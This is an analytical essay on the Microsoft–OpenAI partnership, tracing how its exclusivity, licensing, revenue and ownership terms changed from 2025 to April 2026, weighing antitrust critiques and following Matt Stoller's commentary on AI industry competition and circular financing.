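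Critics can accept that OpenAI needed a rich backer and still object to the exclusivity. Their best evidence is Anthropic, which raised billions from cloud companies without tying itself to only one of them. By January 2025 it had attracted about $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google, according to public figures collected by the FTC staff, and it sold its models on both companies' clouds. But Anthropic made these deals in 2023 and later, after ChatGPT had shown what such models could earn. OpenAI was asking for $1 billion in 2019 with almost nothing to sell, and it may not have found anyone willing to invest that much on looser terms. This defence of the exclusivity is much weaker for the 2023 agreement, which renewed it two months after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI had far more to bargain with.

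The partnership may also have deprived the market of a competitor, Microsoft itself. Executives at one of the cloud companies in the FTC's study agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. The FTC staff did not name the company, but the reasoning fits Microsoft's decision to back OpenAI. The loss to competition depends on how good Microsoft's own models would have been. Its executives felt far behind Google in 2019, so the loss was probably small for the first few years.

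## How did the deal change, and how did Stoller describe the changes?

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. Each time, OpenAI got more freedom to buy computing power or sell its models elsewhere, while Microsoft kept a licence to the technology and a large financial interest. Stoller doesn't seem to have commented on any of the revisions. He wrote instead about Nvidia, the other companies investing in OpenAI, and the AI industry's lobbying.

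| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply OpenAI's computing | Other companies, if Microsoft declines first | Anyone, but OpenAI must buy $250 billion more from Azure | Anyone, with Azure as "primary" partner |
| Which clouds can offer the models to developers | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any, but products reach Azure first |
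| Microsoft's licence | Through 2030 | Through 2032 | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Through 2030 | Until experts confirm AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's stake | Capped share of profits | About 27% of the company | "Major shareholder" |

### Computing from other companies

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. The plan was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to use only Azure. On the same day, Microsoft (2025) replaced its exclusivity on new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI rent new capacity from someone else, but only after offering Microsoft the chance to supply it.

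Microsoft was giving up something it could no longer deliver. The columnist Dave Lee (2025) explained later that year, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Avoiding a Messy Breakup*, that OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft could build. The right of first refusal still let Microsoft keep whatever business it wanted, and presumably let it see OpenAI's expansion plans before competitors did.

The change did not help other companies that wanted to sell OpenAI's models. The application programming interface (API), which developers use to build the models into their own software, stayed exclusive to Azure. Amazon could now rent computers to OpenAI but could not offer the API to its own cloud customers.

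In 2023, Stoller named cloud competition as one of the things to watch in large language models, so the change fell within his interests. But according to the notice from Employ America, his BIG article on Nvidia was out by January 13. That was about a week before the change, so the article could not have been a response to it.

### The threat of an antitrust complaint

OpenAI next wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, which required Microsoft's agreement. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that tensions between the two were "reaching a boiling point" and that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review the contract. In *Monologue*, an episode of his podcast from that week, Ed Zitron called the Microsoft deal the "one big obstacle" to OpenAI's conversion.

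OpenAI is not known to have filed a complaint, and the threat was useful in a negotiation whether or not the terms were illegal. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft than that the terms were illegal, since few companies need a supplier's consent to change their legal form. It also suggests that Microsoft did not control OpenAI outright, because a subsidiary can hardly threaten to report its parent to the authorities. Three months earlier, the CMA had similarly found that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

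### The October 2025 restructuring

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced a settlement. OpenAI's for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft's stake was roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%.

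The stake was worth about ten times what Microsoft had invested, and more than the $92 billion to which the original caps would have limited its return. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board, so Microsoft again got a large financial interest without control.

The new legal form removed one obstacle to an antitrust case, because Microsoft now held shares in a corporation, which clearly count as stock under Section 7. Its 27% stake was larger than du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors, which the Supreme Court found violated Section 7. No American authority is known to have challenged Microsoft's stake.

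Under the revised contract, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal. OpenAI could now develop products with other companies and, except for API products, run them on any cloud. It could also release some models with open weights, which anyone could download and run.

Microsoft got a longer and broader licence in return. In 2019 OpenAI had spoken of licensing only technology developed before AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, so OpenAI could not end Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights by its own announcement. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end sooner, in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI. But the companies' definition of "research" excluded the models' architecture and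 weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and Microsoft kept its rights to those.

Commentators disagreed about which side had done better. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, thought Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. Lee said both sides could live with the deal for now and that it set a timetable for their eventual separation. Both are reasonable readings of a contract whose main terms ran for another five to seven years.

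OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times what Microsoft had invested in the company. Microsoft's investment could not cover the order, and OpenAI was losing money, so other investors would probably have to pay for much of it.

### Microsoft's own models

The October terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted this. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to stay within a computing-power limit far above what the leading models then required.

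In August 2025, Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained itself. In November, it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026), looking back at 2025, described an alliance weakened under pressure as Google's Gemini took market share from ChatGPT and Microsoft struggled with its AI features in Windows 11.

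These moves partly address the complaint that the partnership had removed Microsoft as a competitor. But they came six years after the first investment, and Microsoft could still use OpenAI's models through 2032 if its own performed poorly.

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that the company would rely less on OpenAI. He also predicted how soon AI would automate people's work. In a reply on X, Stoller attacked the predictions but did not discuss the partnership.

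### More investors, and the same suppliers

Stoller's other known post that month was about the $110 billion funding round OpenAI had announced with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. He wrote that this was not actual cash and called it circular financing.

The label fits Amazon, which rents out computers, and Nvidia, which makes the chips inside them, better than it fits SoftBank, which is mainly an investor. Stoller's remark about cash matters less than it may seem, because OpenAI can spend a supplier's cash with that supplier, just as it does with credits, although it is free to spend the cash elsewhere.

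In 2023, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, its only cloud provider and the only other company selling its models. Once Amazon and Nvidia had also invested, OpenAI could make its suppliers compete with one another, and each had less power over it. But if OpenAI ran out of money, several large companies would lose an investment and a major customer at once. Adding investors may therefore increase concerns about circular financing, even though it should reduce concerns about Microsoft's control.

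That summer, Nvidia was considering guaranteeing the loans behind a huge data centre for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), and its shares fell 4.5% in a morning. Nvidia would have to help pay the lenders if the borrower could not, so it would be taking on part of its customer's debts to sell more chips.

### Was it a takeover?

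Liz Hoffman, Semafor's business and finance editor, changed her mind about the original deal. When Semafor broke the news of the $10 billion investment in January 2023, she said on CNBC that people should think of it as more like a takeover than a venture investment. Hoffman (2026) wrote in *M&A has become unrecognizable* on April 23 that this view now seemed "pretty stupid". She explained that Microsoft had neither a straightforward economic stake nor traditional control, and that, without a vote in the boardroom, it stopped Altman's removal by threatening to hire him and his staff.

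Her account is slightly imprecise. Microsoft did have a claim on the profits of OpenAI's for-profit arm, and the CMA thought that Microsoft had influenced Altman's return but had not driven it. But neither point justifies the word "takeover".

Hoffman, who did not conclude that the deal was harmless, called it the "first lesson" in a new kind of deal-making in which "chokepoints matter more than control" and antitrust is an afterthought. Her main example was SpaceX's option to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a coding company that needed SpaceX's computers. Cursor would keep $10 billion even if SpaceX walked away. She remarked that in a normal world, a company invoices its customers rather than spending $60 billion to acquire one.

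Her reconsideration therefore weakens the case of critics who insist that Microsoft had acquired OpenAI, and supports those who object to dependence. It fits Stoller's 2023 approach quite well, since chips and cloud computing are chokepoints as she uses the term. He had never called the deal a takeover, so he had no similar claim to withdraw.

### The terms of April 2026

Four days after Hoffman's article, Microsoft gave up one of the most important chokepoints. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Every earlier revision had kept the API terms, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) pointed out. Microsoft's licence also became non-exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to Microsoft's competitors.

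The amendment may have formalized what OpenAI was already doing. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds when Microsoft gave official permission.

Microsoft also stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue through 2030. Under the companies' October agreement, these payments would have ended once experts verified AGI. The payments now continue regardless of technical progress, up to a fixed total that OpenAI did not disclose.

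The April terms removed most of the remaining exclusivity but did not change Microsoft's stake. OpenAI's products must still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them, and Microsoft can use the models through 2032. Microsoft also remains a large shareholder, though the February round will have reduced its percentage unless it bought more shares.

### The call to unwind the stakes

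Some critics also wanted Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI. In July, the economist Sumit Sharma (2026) argued in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that antitrust authorities should make the big technology companies unwind their holdings in AI developers. Sharma runs NextGen Competition, George Rakis's group.

Stoller relied on the 2023 Merger Guidelines, in which the FTC and the Justice Department explain how they assess deals. Guideline 11 covers minority stakes, which can harm competition by giving an investor influence over a rival or access to its confidential information, or by weakening the investor's own reasons to compete. For example, suppose a customer who brings in $100 of profit switches from Microsoft's AI assistant to ChatGPT. Microsoft loses the $100, but its 27% share of OpenAI's profit grows by $27, so it has somewhat less reason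 to compete for that customer.

Sharma also cited Microsoft's correspondence from the Musk trial. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had been "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". He feared that OpenAI would "ditch Azure for AWS", Amazon's cloud, criticise Microsoft in public and then share some important innovation with its competitors. Sharma concludes that a key purpose of the investment was to protect Microsoft's cloud business. This is plausible, and it makes the comparison with du Pont closer. But every supplier worries about losing a promising customer, and Scott gave another motive in an email of June 2019, his alarm at Google's lead. Microsoft has also since agreed to much of what he feared. OpenAI can now sell its models on Amazon's cloud and has Amazon as an investor.

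The other part of Sharma's argument is about financial risk. When an AI developer's valuation rises, its investors can record the increase as profit. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon's earnings included $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic. If valuations fell, these gains would turn into losses just as the developers were cutting their spending on cloud computing. Sharma fears that one company's failure would then spread to the others.

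Selling the shares would only partly solve this. Microsoft would still depend on OpenAI's $250 billion of Azure orders, and the buyers would take on the risk that the shares lose value. Sharma's proposal is stronger on competition, because he wants to end the contractual restraints as well as the stakes.

A group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that it had undermined OpenAI by forcing the company to use only Azure. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The ruling does not settle Sharma's argument, because the users complained about exclusive supply, while he wants the government to act against Microsoft's shareholding.

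### What Stoller wrote about instead

That same month, Stoller (2026) accused executives at the top AI companies of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" about the technology in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, an essay that first appeared in BIG. He thought the companies were probably unprofitable, despite having raised hundreds of billions of dollars, and were competing fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese models.

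Sharma thinks the contracts and shared ownership create only "the appearance of competition", whereas Stoller treats the competition as real and doubts that the business can last. Both could be right if OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other on price while their investors, who also sell AI products, hold back from competing with them, but Stoller did not draw this distinction.

Eleven days later, Stoller and the journalist David Dayen devoted an episode of their podcast, *Organized Money*, to Colorado's AI law. They presented legal liability as what AI companies really fear, and said that big technology companies had stepped in at the last moment to avoid being liable for their products (Dayen and Stoller, 2026). This is close to Stoller's 2023 position that AI should be governed through general legal concepts such as fraud.

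Stoller is not known to have expressed concern about Microsoft's control of OpenAI, so his later criticism of mutual financing among many companies can't be described as a shift from that concern. The February post on circular financing dealt with chips and cloud computing, the two markets he had picked out in 2023, so his subject had changed more than his view. He may have become more sceptical about the technology. In 2023 he thought AI was probably not overhyped, and by 2026 he was attacking an executive's forecasts of automation, but he acknowledged in the September essay that AI's capabilities were improving.

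Stoller's description of OpenAI changed most clearly. In 2023 he used it as an example of a small firm that had outdone Google, and by September 2026 he counted it among the powerful companies that wanted to write their own rules. OpenAI had grown enormously in the meantime, so he could reach that judgement without changing his principles.
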